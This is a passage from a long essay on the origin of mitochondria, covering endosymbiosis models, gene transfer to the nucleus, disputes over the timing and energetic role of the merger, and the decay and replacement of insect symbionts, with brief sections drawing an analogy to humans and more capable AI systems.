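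Later accounts keep the exchange of waste but change the partners or how the bacterium got inside. Purificación López-García and David Moreira favour the account in which a bacterium took in the archaeon first and the mitochondrion's ancestor joined later. They suppose that this ancestor could use sulphur compounds. In the "inside-out" account, bacteria lived on the archaeon's surface among its arms, which spread round them and finally fused. The branching arms of cultured Asgard archaea make this easier to picture, but nobody has observed the fusion. *Mitochondria* describes a proposal that needs no exchange of chemicals, in which a heat-loving archaeon gained a bacterium that kept it warm in cooler water.

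Krishnan, Zachar and colleagues (2026), in *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model*, tested one part of these accounts mathematically, asking whether an exchange of waste would be enough to make two free-living species stay attached. In their model, the host releases a waste product that slows the host's growth as it builds up, and the other species eats the waste. They then added a mutant host that could hold the waste-eaters on its surface. A covered surface cannot take in food, but it is shielded from the waste. When the benefit of shielding outweighed the loss of food, the mutants replaced the ordinary hosts.

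The free-living partners disappeared as well, but only if the attached cells used up most of the waste before it could leak out and hosts passed them on to their offspring without fail. When the team removed the poisonous waste and let ordinary crowding limit the population instead, the mutants never spread, so the result depends on a particular kind of waste. The team chose the model's numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them in any organism. The model ends with one cell attached to the outside of the other. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that hosts which wrapped round their partners would have gained still more from the shielding, but they did not model that step.

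### Losing genes and moving them

Once inside, the bacterium lived in a stable, well-supplied place, and many of its genes became unnecessary. A cell wall protects a free-living bacterium from bursting, but inside another cell it mostly hinders the exchange of materials with the host. Genes for swimming, sensing the surroundings and making substances that the host already supplied could decay without harm. Endosymbionts can also lose useful genes by chance, because each host passes on only a limited number of endosymbionts, and those with a damaged gene can happen to take over.

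The size of the loss depends on the starting point. Bastien Boussau and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the ancestor of the alphaproteobacteria had between 3,000 and 5,000 genes. Chen and colleagues reviewed reconstructions of the first mitochondrion that contain between 396 and 1,026 protein families, but these omit families that left no recognisable descendants. Among living eukaryotes, the jakobids have kept the most protein-coding genes in their mitochondria, up to 66. In several species these include genes for the bacterial type of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Nearly all other eukaryotes have replaced that enzyme with a virus-like one encoded in the nucleus.

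Many of the missing genes moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks down, pieces of its DNA can reach the nucleus, and the cell sometimes inserts them into a chromosome while repairing a break. Peter Thorsness and Thomas Fox measured this in yeast in 1990. They took cells that lacked a working copy of a gene they needed to grow and put the gene into the cells' mitochondria, where it did not work, so only cells in which the gene had moved to the nucleus could grow. This happened at a rate of about 2 in 100,000 per cell per generation, and transfer in the opposite direction was at least 100,000 times rarer. A cell has many mitochondria and can survive losing one, but it usually has a single nucleus and dies if that breaks open.

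Most mitochondrial DNA that reaches the nucleus is useless. A transferred gene works only if it lands near a sequence that switches genes on, and it usually also needs an extra stretch of DNA that directs its protein back to the mitochondrion. Human chromosomes contain hundreds of fragments of mitochondrial DNA that never became working genes.

When a nuclear copy of a mitochondrial gene does work, the cell briefly has two working copies and can lose either without harm. If the nuclear copy fails, another can arrive later, but if the mitochondrial copy fails, the gene can return only by transfer from the nucleus, which is much rarer. Over many generations, genes therefore move to the nucleus even if neither location is better for them.

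In 1999, Keith Adams, Jeffrey Palmer and colleagues found legumes partway through this process. They followed *cox2*, a gene for a respiratory protein that sits in the mitochondrial DNA of most plants. Some legumes had working copies in both the mitochondrion and the nucleus, while in others one of the two was inactive. Joan Slonczewski, in her essay on mitochondria and machines, attributes the decay of the mitochondrial copy to faster mutation there. Mitochondrial DNA does mutate faster than nuclear DNA in animals, but in plants it usually changes more slowly, and plant genes have still kept moving to the nucleus.

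In animals, genes have almost stopped moving from the mitochondria to the nucleus. In human mitochondria, the three-letter DNA sequence TGA codes for the amino acid tryptophan, but in the rest of the cell it marks the end of a protein. If a mitochondrial gene reached the nucleus today, the cell would usually make only a fragment of its protein.

### Bringing proteins in and sending ATP out

A gene in the nucleus is useful to the mitochondrion only if its protein can get inside. Ribosomes in the surrounding cell make the protein, and helper proteins keep it from folding too early. Most proteins bound for the interior begin with a positively charged tag of perhaps 15 to 50 amino acids. Receptors on the mitochondrion's surface recognise the tag and pass the protein to a channel in the outer membrane. The protein then enters a second channel in the inner membrane. The inside of the mitochondrion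 is negatively charged, which pulls the positive tag through. A motor protein powered by ATP draws in the rest, an enzyme cuts off the tag, and the protein folds.

The parts of this machine have different origins. Chen and colleagues concluded that the outer channel and the main families of inner channel proteins evolved in early eukaryotes. Záhonová and colleagues found that the motor protein and the enzyme that removes the tag descend from alphaproteobacteria. Import is also among the last functions that mitochondria lose. Chen and colleagues compared eight species, from people to *Giardia*, and found only 13 protein families common to all of them, including parts of the import machinery and of the pathway that builds iron-sulphur clusters.

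The host also needed a way to get ATP out of the mitochondrion. A free-living bacterium makes ATP for itself and does not need to export it, and ATP cannot cross the inner membrane on its own. In modern cells, a protein called the ADP/ATP carrier moves one molecule of ATP out for each molecule of ADP, its spent form, that it brings in. ATP has one more negative charge than ADP, so the voltage across the membrane drives ATP out and ADP in.

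The carrier belongs to a large family of transporters that Chen and colleagues also count as a eukaryotic invention. The transporter that rickettsias use to take ATP from their hosts is an unrelated protein that works in the opposite direction, so the mitochondrion did not get its export system simply by reversing a parasite's transporter. The exchange also ties respiration to the host's use of ATP. When a cell uses little ATP, little ADP returns to the mitochondrion, and respiration slows. How much this energy supply changed the host is disputed.

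### The genes that stayed

Of the 37 genes in human mitochondrial DNA, 22 are for transfer RNAs, which bring amino acids to the ribosome, and two are for the ribosome's own RNA. The other 13 code for proteins. MitoCarta3.0, a standard inventory of human mitochondrial proteins, lists 1,136 genes, so about 1.1 per cent of them remain in the mitochondrion.

This share varies between species. The mitochondrial DNA of *Mantamonas sphyraenae*, a single-celled eukaryote, has 62 protein-coding genes. Chen and colleagues predicted only 353 mitochondrial proteins in total, so nearly 18 per cent would be encoded in the mitochondrion itself. This mitochondrion is gene-rich by modern standards, but it still gets most of its proteins from outside.

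To make the proteins encoded by just 13 mitochondrial genes, a human cell has to maintain a second set of ribosomes and import about 80 proteins into the mitochondrion to build them. If every gene could move to the nucleus without a disadvantage to the cell, we would expect the last few to have moved long ago.

John Allen argues that some genes must stay in the mitochondrion because respiration needs local control. The respiratory chain passes electrons from one protein complex to the next, and if one complex is in short supply, electrons back up and form damaging by-products. A mitochondrion with its own genes can make more of the missing part where the shortage is, whereas the nucleus would have to send the part to every mitochondrion, including those that already have enough. The evidence fits his argument well. All 13 proteins encoded by human mitochondrial DNA belong to the respiratory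 chain or to the enzyme that makes ATP. Chen and colleagues examined five groups of eukaryotes that have lost their mitochondrial DNA, and all are anaerobes or parasites. But in humans, one of the chain's complexes is encoded entirely by nuclear genes, so local control cannot be necessary for every part.

Another explanation is that some proteins are hard to import. The 13 proteins sit within the inner membrane and are strongly water-repellent, so they might clump in the watery cell, or the cell might send them to the wrong membrane. Soybeans, which are legumes, provide good evidence for this. Their *cox2* protein made from the nuclear gene is less water-repellent in one region than the mitochondrial version, and researchers found that import required this change. However, cells import large numbers of the ADP/ATP carrier, which crosses the membrane six times.

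The two explanations are compatible. Iain Johnston and Ben Williams compared more than 2,000 mitochondrial genomes in 2016 and found that mitochondria were more likely to keep genes whose proteins were water-repellent or were at the core of a respiratory complex. The chemical make-up of the gene's DNA also mattered.

### Proteins that never belonged to the bacterium

Only some of the 1,123 human nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins came from the bacterium. Once a cell can import any protein with the right tag into the mitochondrion, a host protein that gains the tag by mutation can enter too, as can a protein encoded by a gene acquired from an unrelated microbe.

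Chen and colleagues estimated that the mitochondrion of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes had about 1,438 proteins, with a plausible range from 842 to 1,868. Of those with an identifiable prokaryotic source, only about 15 per cent came from alphaproteobacteria, although no other group supplied more. The team also traced 790 of 1,135 human mitochondrial proteins, about 70 per cent, back to that ancestral mitochondrion. Earlier studies had traced only 14 to 16 per cent, because they counted a protein as ancestral only if it had recognisable relatives among the alphaproteobacteria. Most of the human set is therefore very old, but little of it can be shown to come from the original bacterium, perhaps partly because some bacterial proteins have changed too much to recognise.

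Different lineages then kept changing their sets of mitochondrial proteins. People and yeast share only about two-thirds of theirs. Among single-celled parasites, *Trypanosoma* has 1,666 and *Giardia* has 59. Plants expanded their set mainly by duplicating genes and by redirecting proteins to mitochondria from elsewhere in the cell.

The bacterium's genes also took on few roles outside the organelle. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, the alphaproteobacterial contribution is almost entirely confined to mitochondrial functions. Some biologists expected a number of an organelle's genes to survive its loss because their proteins had taken on work elsewhere in the cell. Záhonová and colleagues looked for such genes in oxymonads, which have lost their mitochondria, and found none. They suggest that there may be very few such genes, or none at all, though their method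 can detect only genes that still clearly resemble alphaproteobacterial ones.

### Control after the merger

Bacteria usually divide by assembling a ring of the protein FtsZ inside the cell. Jakobids and some algae still use FtsZ to divide their mitochondria. Animals and fungi have lost it. In their cells, a protein from the surrounding cell forms a ring around the outside of the mitochondrion and pinches it in two. Chen and colleagues found that much of the human division machinery dates from after the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, so the host kept gaining control over division long after the merger was complete.

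The number of mitochondria also depends on the host. Nuclear genes code for the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA and for the protein that packages it, and a cell with more of the packaging protein generally has more copies of the DNA. A human cell may have hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, while a mature red blood cell has none because it destroys them all as it develops. Endurance training switches on nuclear genes that lead muscle cells to make more mitochondria.

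Cells also remove individual mitochondria that have failed. One of the best-studied methods relies on protein import. A healthy mitochondrion continually imports a protein called PINK1 and breaks it down. A mitochondrion that has lost its voltage cannot import it, so PINK1 collects on the surface and activates another protein, Parkin, which helps mark the mitochondrion for disposal. The cell then wraps it in a membrane and digests it. People who inherit two faulty copies of the gene for either protein often develop Parkinson's disease unusually early.

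Mitochondria still affect the rest of the cell. They take up and release calcium, which cells use as a signal, and Chen and colleagues think mitochondria already did this in the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. When respiration goes wrong, by-products of oxygen leak out and change the activity of nuclear genes. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the protein ATFS-1 normally enters the mitochondrion, which destroys it. If import falters, the protein goes to the nucleus instead and turns on genes for repair.

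The most drastic signal leads to the death of the whole cell. Cytochrome c is a small protein that carries electrons between two complexes of the respiratory chain. When an animal cell is severely damaged or receives certain signals from outside, proteins called BAX and BAK open holes in the outer membrane of its mitochondria, and cytochrome c escapes into the rest of the cell. There it helps form a structure that activates protein-cutting enzymes, which dismantle the cell. Animals use this process to shape developing organs and to remove dangerous cells.

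Some biologists have suggested that this ability to kill began as a weapon that the ancestral bacterium could have used against a host that tried to get rid of it, but the history of the pathway fits this idea poorly. The genes for cytochrome c, BAX and BAK are in the nucleus. Chen and colleagues found that only a small part of the human cell-death machinery goes back to the ancestral mitochondrion, and that animals probably gained much of the rest long after the bacterium had lost the ability to live alone.

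## Was the host already the more capable partner?

The host controls the mitochondrion today, but that does not show which cell was more capable when they met. The merger model assumes it was the host. A more capable cell would have had something like an internal skeleton, separate compartments, a nucleus and the means to swallow other cells. Biologists broadly agree that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes had all of these and a mitochondrion, but they disagree about the order in which these features appeared.

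In mitochondria-early views, such as Martin and Müller's hydrogen hypothesis, the host was a simple archaeon, and most of the cell's complexity developed after the bacterium entered and because of it. In mitochondria-late views, the archaeon's descendants had already developed most of that complexity, and the bacterium joined a cell that resembled a eukaryote in many ways. Some accounts, including the inside-out one, make no strong claim about the order.

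### Dating the host's genes

Kay and colleagues used duplicated genes to infer the order of events. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident and keep both copies, which then diverge and take on different functions. ARP2 and ARP3, two proteins that make the cell's skeleton branch, arose this way from an ancestral actin gene. Modern eukaryotes need a branching skeleton to engulf food, so this way of engulfing can't be older than those duplications.

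Biologists turn the differences between two copies of a gene into a date with a molecular clock, a statistical model of how fast genes change. The team used a relaxed clock, which lets the rate vary between branches. They built a tree of archaea, bacteria and eukaryotes from 62 genes and dated it using 18 fossil dates. Eukaryotes appear on this tree twice, once through genes from the host and once through genes from the bacterium, and the team required each split between eukaryotic groups to have the same date in both places. They then used the tree to date duplications in 135 gene families, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin.

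No gene directly records the bacterium's arrival, so the team had to infer when it happened. Eukaryotes gain duplicated genes much faster than prokaryotes do, and duplicates of alphaproteobacterial genes began to accumulate soon after the mitochondrion's lineage split from its known relatives. Some of the earliest now work in the nucleus, and others help import proteins into the mitochondrion. The team concluded that the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and estimated that 85 per cent of the archaeal duplications had happened before then.

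| Event | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Host's lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Duplication that produced ARP3 | 2.90–2.47 |
| Duplication that produced gamma-tubulin, which organises the skeleton's hollow fibres | 2.84–2.41 |
| One enzyme for copying DNA into RNA becomes three | 2.91–2.34 |
| Proteins that serve the cell's digestive compartments begin to diversify | from about 2.4 |
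| Mitochondrion's lineage splits from the known alphaproteobacteria | 2.37–2.13 |
| Duplication that produced TIM44, part of the mitochondrial import machinery | 2.22–2.00 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

The case for an early skeleton is fairly good. The case for an early nucleus is more indirect, because the method cannot date genes without prokaryotic relatives, and many parts of the nucleus, such as its pores, seem to be eukaryotic inventions. The team relied instead on proteins that now work in the nucleus and had already begun to diverge. It allows that the host may have had only a forerunner of the nucleus, or some way of separating DNA copying from protein making. It also could not tell whether the digestive compartments came before the mitochondrion, so the dates do not settle whether the host swallowed the bacterium. The team does not claim that the host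 was as large or as complex as a modern eukaryote.

The dates depend on which living relatives biologists have found so far. Earlier studies put the split on the host's side between 2.90 and 2.09 billion years ago and the split on the mitochondrion's side between 2.70 and 0.91 billion years ago. When Kay and colleagues varied the shape of the tree and the fossil dates, the long gap between the two splits remained.

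### Doubts about a late arrival

Chen and colleagues also concluded that the mitochondrion came late, but with an older method that now looks unreliable. It measures the branch of a gene's family tree between the gene's split from its prokaryotic relatives and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, and treats a short branch as a sign of recent arrival. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Eugene Koonin's group tested the method on genes for the respiratory machinery. These genes presumably all arrived with the bacterium, so their branches should have been about equally long, but the lengths varied more than a hundredfold. The group suspects that branch length mostly reflects how much a gene had to change to work in its new surroundings.

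Koonin's group still favours a late arrival for the mitochondrion, because the Asgard archaea contributed many more genes than the bacterium did. This is weaker evidence about timing than it may seem, since the host's descendants could have used those genes to build a complex cell after the bacterium arrived. The Asgard archaea grown in laboratories have many of the relevant genes and keep their DNA somewhat apart from their ribosomes, yet they are about as small and simple as ordinary prokaryotes.

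The biochemist Dave Speijer replied to Kay and colleagues in *Eukaryogenesis*. A bacterium that used oxygen would have leaked damaging by-products into its host. By the lowest estimate Speijer cites, about one in 500 oxygen molecules used in respiration becomes a source of damage. The bacterium's ancestors had adapted to oxygen, but Speijer thinks the host's had not, so the host's genes would have mutated quickly while selection favoured repairs and other compensating changes. This burst could make gene duplications that happened soon after the merger appear, on a molecular clock, to predate it by hundreds of millions of years. Speijer also cites earlier work which found that mitochondria gained about 75 new protein parts that at first only supported components weakened by mutations.

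This is a reasonable explanation of how the dates could be wrong, but Speijer has not shown that it happened. The 75 parts belong to the mitochondrion, so they are only an analogy for what happened to the host's genes. The argument also works only if the host was unprepared for oxygen, and the Texas group's work on Heimdallarchaeia suggests that the host could already cope with it. Speijer acknowledges that a large majority of researchers in the field accept the late view.

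Speijer's other objection is harder to answer. If complex hosts lived for hundreds of millions of years without mitochondria, we might expect some of their descendants to survive without them today, but every known eukaryote has a mitochondrion or had an ancestor with one. One reply is that cells with mitochondria outcompeted the rest, but Speijer says this fits badly with a theory in which the mitochondrion contributed so little. He thinks finding a living archaeon that has a nucleus and can engulf other cells would prove him wrong.

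### How much energy did mitochondria add?

The best-known argument for the early view is about energy. In 2010 the biochemist Nick Lane and William Martin claimed that eukaryotes have on average about 200,000 times more energy per gene (a cell's energy supply divided by its number of genes) than prokaryotes. They argued that complex cells need many more genes, which make many more proteins, and that prokaryotes lacked the energy for this. In their view, mitochondria made complexity possible, so complexity could not have come first. *Early evolution without a tree of life*, a later defence of the argument, gives the advantage from mitochondria as 10,000 to 100,000 times and the advantage from using oxygen as only about 20 times.

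The mitochondrion was supposed to help in two ways. Bacteria make ATP at their cell membrane, and as a cell grows, its surface increases more slowly than its volume. Mitochondria make ATP on folded membranes inside the cell, which can have a much larger area. Large bacteria must also maintain many copies of their whole genome, roughly in proportion to their size, while a eukaryote can grow with a single nuclear genome and multiply only the tiny genomes in its mitochondria.

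The evidence was thin, since it came from 12 eukaryotes and 55 prokaryotes, according to *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity*. Other biologists questioned whether energy per gene means anything in evolution. Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov estimated how much energy cells of many sizes use for growth and upkeep, and found that it rises smoothly with cell volume, with no jump between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. In this view, a eukaryote has more energy mainly because it is bigger. Their *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017) concluded that eukaryotes are no more efficient than prokaryotes and that there is no reason to think the mitochondrion's membranes directly caused the transition from one to the other.

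Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez (2022) noticed a pattern that Lynch and Marinov had played down in the same data: the area of mitochondrial membrane grows faster than the cell's outer surface, as it would if large cells needed the extra room. They therefore calculated the size at which a cell without mitochondria runs out of membrane, by comparing the area it needs for respiration with the largest area it could spare. The energy needed for growth rises with volume to the power of 0.97, but surface area rises only with volume to the power of two-thirds. A cell with 1,000 times the volume therefore has 100 times the surface but needs about 800 times the energy for growth.

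The size limit depends heavily on the cell's shape, how fast it divides and how much of its membrane it uses for respiration. A spherical cell that divides every hour and devotes 8 per cent of its membrane to respiration reaches the limit at about 1 cubic micrometre, roughly the size of *E. coli*. If it takes ten hours to divide, the limit rises to about 500 cubic micrometres. A slow-growing, flattened cell that devotes 18 per cent of its membrane to respiration could exceed 100,000. Living eukaryotes start at about 1 cubic micrometre, well within the prokaryotic range. Mitochondria also saved little energy when genomes were small. *Andalucia godoyi*, a jakobid whose mitochondrial genome is the closest known to the ancestral kind, has about 20 million DNA letters in its nucleus, compared with about 16 million in the largest prokaryotic genomes.

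Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez concluded that the first eukaryotes probably did not need mitochondria, but that later ones did to grow large while still dividing quickly. This could help explain why no complex cells without mitochondria have survived from that time. Mitochondria may have given a small advantage at first, and a decisive one once cells that had them began to grow larger than their rivals could.

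### Martin's reply

Martin disputes the critics' calculations. In *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, he objects that Lynch and Marinov count both the ATP a cell spends making an amino acid and the ATP it could have gained by burning the ingredients instead, which gives an average of 23.5 ATP per amino acid. Martin puts the figure at about 0.28 for *E. coli* growing on glucose, because the cell gains ATP while making several of the most common amino acids. According to *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* (Martin, 2026), an *E. coli* cell would need 44 billion ATP to divide by Lynch's method, but growth experiments show that it makes only about 10 billion. To make 44 billion, it would have to get about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose, when the most it can get is roughly 30.

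The objection seems sound for Lynch's totals, but it does little to restore the factor of 200,000. By Martin's own estimate, the method overstates energy needs about fourfold in *E. coli* and eightfold in mammals, and an error of that size could not account for the absence of a 200,000-fold gap. He also makes the same objection to Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez, although they say they left out the energy a cell could have gained by burning its ingredients, and their calculated energy use agrees with measurements.

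Lynch and Marinov's data have problems too. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* checked 80 of their 246 published values against the cited sources and found that more than half of the 80 had been altered or did not appear there. This is a serious failure of scholarship, but the critique was not intended to dispute the smooth relation between size and energy.

Defenders of the early view also say that critics overlook the energy needed to evolve new proteins. Most mutations are useless or harmful, so a lineage makes many failed proteins before a useful one arises. According to *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology*, this trial and error would have used far more energy than making the finished proteins, and mitochondria supplied that energy. But the failures can be spread over many cells and generations, so it is unclear why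 any one cell would need a large energy surplus.

Martin has since calculated how much energy one kind of host could have saved. An archaeon that lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide would have had to make its own amino acids. If genes from the bacterium allowed it to import them instead, it would have saved about 24 millimoles of ATP for each gram of new cells. Joining the amino acids in a gram of cells into protein takes about 19 millimoles, so the host would have had enough energy to make a second set of proteins, which could have evolved new functions. A host that also made its own ammonia from nitrogen gas would have saved about 74 millimoles, enough for nearly four sets.

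These gains are useful, but they depend on the host's diet, which is still disputed. Martin also describes salt-loving archaea that made a similar change of diet by acquiring many bacterial genes, without acquiring an organelle. They did not become complex, so more energy was evidently not enough by itself. Some carry more than 20 copies of their genome, which Martin suggests may be how they used the surplus energy.

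*Breath-giving cooperation* takes a middle position. Some eukaryotes have lost working mitochondria and have hardly more genes than the largest prokaryotes, which suggests that a cell can engulf others without mitochondrial power. According to the review, though, genomes very likely needed that power to reach their eventual size. The ancestors of these species had mitochondria, so the examples show only that such a cell can survive without them.

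Martin also thinks that the late view relies on too great a coincidence. Of the roughly 10<sup>40</sup> prokaryotic cells that have ever lived, only one became the mitochondrion and only one became its host. If the host's complexity and the mitochondrion arose independently, he argues, the odds of both happening were one in 10<sup>80</sup>. But the odds multiply only if the two events were unrelated. A host that could already take in bacteria would have had many chances to keep one, so the second event could have been much less rare.

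### What this means for the comparison with AI

If the early view is right, both founders were small microbes without a nucleus, and the capability that distinguishes eukaryotes came from their union, so the host was not a superior cell absorbing a lesser one. Martin goes further and calls the bacterium "the biochemically stronger partner", because its way of obtaining carbon and energy replaced the host's. On that view, an analogy that casts AI as the stronger partner should compare it to the bacterium, not the host.

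If the late view is right, as the evidence now suggests, the parallel is closer. The host had a more elaborate body than the bacterium and could probably draw material inside itself. But on Kay and colleagues' dates, its lineage had split from its known relatives roughly 600 to 850 million years before the merger, and its new parts accumulated gradually over that time, so it was not a newcomer that had suddenly overtaken an established rival. It also lacked the core of the machinery that eukaryotes use to make ATP with oxygen, which came from the bacterium. The host's descendants may have needed that machinery to become both large and fast-growing.

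The host's advantage was structural. It could not understand the bacterium, foresee what a merger would bring or decide to keep its partner alive. Natural selection preserved the pairs that left more descendants. An AI system more capable than people would presumably be better at planning and at predicting their behavior, and neither partner had that kind of advantage in either version of the cell's history.

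## Is an absorbed partner's place secure?

After the merger, natural selection also kept acting inside the cell. A cell usually has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA, and the copies can differ. A version that multiplies faster than the others becomes more common in the cell, even when it harms the cell. Biologists call such DNA selfish, meaning only that it spreads without helping the organism that carries it.

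### Conflict inside the cell

Baker's yeast is the clearest case because it can survive without respiration by fermenting sugar. Yeast cells that lose the ability to respire grow into unusually small colonies, so biologists call them petites. According to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, about 1 per cent of cells become petites. A petite's mitochondrial DNA has usually lost large stretches, including every gene for a protein. The remaining DNA is often a single fragment repeated end to end.

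When a petite mates with a normal cell, the two fuse and their mitochondrial DNA mixes. Bradshaw, Yoshida and Ling (2017), in *Regulation of Small Mitochondrial DNA Replicative Advantage by Ribonucleotide Reductase*, describe some petites whose damaged DNA displaces the normal DNA so thoroughly that more than 95 per cent of the resulting colonies cannot respire.

A model in *Contingency and selection in mitochondrial genome dynamics* helps explain this. It assumes that the two parents contribute equal amounts of mitochondrial DNA and that each repeat of the fragment competes as if it were a whole genome. A normal yeast mitochondrial genome is about 80,000 DNA letters long. If a petite's fragment is 1,000 letters long, the petite contributes 80 fragments for every normal genome, so about 99 per cent of the competitors are damaged. Longer fragments have a smaller advantage. After a few cell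 divisions, each cell has only one kind of mitochondrial DNA.

The damaged DNA outcompetes normal DNA inside the cell, but it harms the cell. Petites cannot live on glycerol or alcohol, and they grow slowly when oxygen is available, so normal yeast outgrows them in the wild. The damaged DNA can last only by reaching new cells through mating. *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes a laboratory experiment in which petites spread through yeast populations that mated with unrelated cells. Wild yeast mates mostly with close relatives, so the damaged DNA has few new cells to enter.

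Most animals and plants have a stricter safeguard. Offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother, so mitochondrial DNA from two families rarely ends up in the same cell, and a fast-copying mutant cannot easily spread from one family to another. Such a mutant can still arise within a family. According to *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, common starlings in Australia have two versions of mitochondrial DNA, one of which does better inside cells but lowers the bird's fitness.

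Inheritance through the mother also creates a new conflict, because mitochondria in males have no descendants. Many flowering plants make both pollen and seeds, but most pass on their mitochondria only through seeds. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen therefore doesn't reduce the mitochondria's transmission, and increases it if the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds. Such mutations have appeared in well over a hundred plant species, typically when rearranged pieces of mitochondrial DNA formed a new gene. Nuclear genes are also passed on through pollen, so selection favours nuclear "restorer" genes that block the new gene, often by destroying its RNA. *Positive selection on mitochondria may eliminate heritable microbes from arthropod populations* explains that some bacteria that insects inherit from their mothers likewise favour daughters over sons.

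Mitochondria and their cells still come into conflict after about two billion years of living together. But these conflicts mostly threaten particular cells or families, and they have not driven mitochondria out of yeast or flowering plants.

### Why small captive genomes decay

An absorbed partner's genome can also deteriorate through chance alone, and the best evidence comes from insects. Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* makes these amino acids inside special aphid cells. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports that almost all of the roughly 5,000 aphid species carry it.

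Because an aphid passes only a small sample of its *Buchnera* to each of its offspring, a slightly harmful mutation can take over by luck. In the much larger populations of free-living bacteria, selection would usually remove the mutation. Free-living bacteria can also replace a damaged gene with an intact copy from another bacterium (recombination), but *Buchnera* lives in isolation and has no such source. Each time the least damaged lineage dies out by chance, the best remaining one is more damaged, so the damage keeps accumulating. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. According to *Extended genomes*, it may take several million years and can leave the symbiont unable to survive.

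Insect symbionts show this damage. Bennett and Moran report that some have fewer than 150 genes, and that the proteins they still make are less stable than those of free-living relatives. *Buchnera*, which lives in aphids, constantly makes one protective protein at levels that *E. coli* reaches only in extreme heat. Even so, heat that an aphid survives can kill its *Buchnera*.

The host also becomes trapped. Aphids that lose *Buchnera* to antibiotics produce few or no young, even on a diet that supplies the missing nutrients, because aphids have evolved for so long with the bacterium always present. In mealybugs and psyllids, which also feed on sap, the host's own chromosomes now contain genes for building the bacterium's outer covering. These host genes let the bacterium lose still more of its own, and the host must then make up for those losses too. Bennett and Moran call this process an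 "evolutionary rabbit hole".

A symbiont may first lose its independence through selection rather than decay. *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly passed the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* through a squid species that was new to it. Mutations in a single regulatory gene made the bacterium better at living in the squid and worse at living outside. Selection can therefore begin to make it harder for a symbiont to return to independent life within a short experiment, well before the slower effects of the ratchet appear.

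Mitochondria also have small genomes that rarely recombine in animals, yet they have not decayed enough to limit their hosts in the same way. Bennett and Moran give two reasons. Female animals screen out many harmful mitochondrial mutations as their eggs develop. More importantly, the genes that control mitochondrial replication are now in the nucleus. In an insect symbiont, a mutation in such a gene can help one bacterium outgrow its neighbours at the insect's expense, but mitochondria have few genes left in which this could happen. If they are right, mitochondria have lasted partly because they no longer control their own replication.

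### Partners that hosts replaced

An insect with a failing symbiont can sometimes gain another. In the aphid *Cinara cedri*, a second bacterium now makes some of the amino acids that *Buchnera* once made, and *Buchnera* has lost the genes for them. In cicadas and sharpshooters, the bacterium *Sulcia* has remained while a newer species has replaced its original partner. A newcomer starts with a large set of working genes but then begins to lose them too.

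Mealybugs have an even closer arrangement, in which one bacterium lives inside another. The outer one, *Tremblaya*, descends from a single infection of a mealybug ancestor. In the citrus mealybug, *Tremblaya* has lost parts of its own protein-making machinery and seems to depend on the bacterium inside it. When biologists sequenced the genomes of five mealybug species and their symbionts, they found that the inner bacteria came from several separate infections of different ages, so the bacterium doing this essential job had been replaced. A commentary from Peer Community in Evolutionary Biology describes this as the surprise of the work, since interdependence had not prevented replacement.

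*Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how a newly introduced bacterium displaced an old symbiont in grain beetles. The beetles normally carry *Shikimatogenerans*, which supplies an ingredient for their hard outer shell. The researchers injected about 6,000 cells of *Sodalis praecaptivus* into female beetles. Within a week the injected bacteria had multiplied to more than ten million, and mothers passed them to about 94 per cent of their offspring. *Sodalis* invaded the organs that housed *Shikimatogenerans*, whose cells became swollen and misshapen. None of the six infected beetles examined in the third generation still had *Shikimatogenerans*, while uninfected beetles kept it.

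Almost none of the injected female beetles survived for 80 days, compared with 80 per cent of the uninfected ones, and the injected females produced fewer larvae. The old symbiont barely changed its gene activity in response to the invader, and Krüsemer and colleagues think it no longer could. They do not count this as a complete replacement, because *Sodalis* has not taken over the old symbiont's function. The infected beetles might well have died out in nature, but the experiment shows that a useful partner can lose its place to one that harms the host.

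The single-celled predator *Euplotes* is an extreme case of partner turnover. It dies without bacteria in its cell, and each population relies on one of three kinds. In *Ancient symbiosis, recent symbionts*, Boscaro, Syberg-Olsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether one kind was the original partner that the other two had replaced. An old symbiont should have a small genome with few broken genes and a family tree that matches its host's. The genomes they sequenced were large and full of broken genes, and the one family tree they could test did not match. They concluded that *Euplotes* keeps acquiring new bacteria, probably from its food, and that each kind decays until another replaces it. In UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), Patrick Keeling, a member of the team, had earlier compared this to changing clothes.

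### Mitochondria that cells reduced or lost

No known eukaryote has replaced its mitochondria with a different bacterium. Záhonová and colleagues found evidence against the best recent candidates, *Giardia* and its relatives. But many eukaryotes that live with little oxygen have reduced their mitochondria, and at least one group has lost them.

Hydrogenosomes are one reduced form of mitochondria. They make ATP by a kind of fermentation, which produces less of it than respiration, and most have lost their DNA. Mitosomes, such as those in *Giardia*, make no ATP, so the cell makes it by breaking down food outside the organelle. The most widely shared function of these reduced organelles is building iron-sulphur clusters. A cell that has no other source of these clusters cannot lose the organelle, however little energy the organelle provides.

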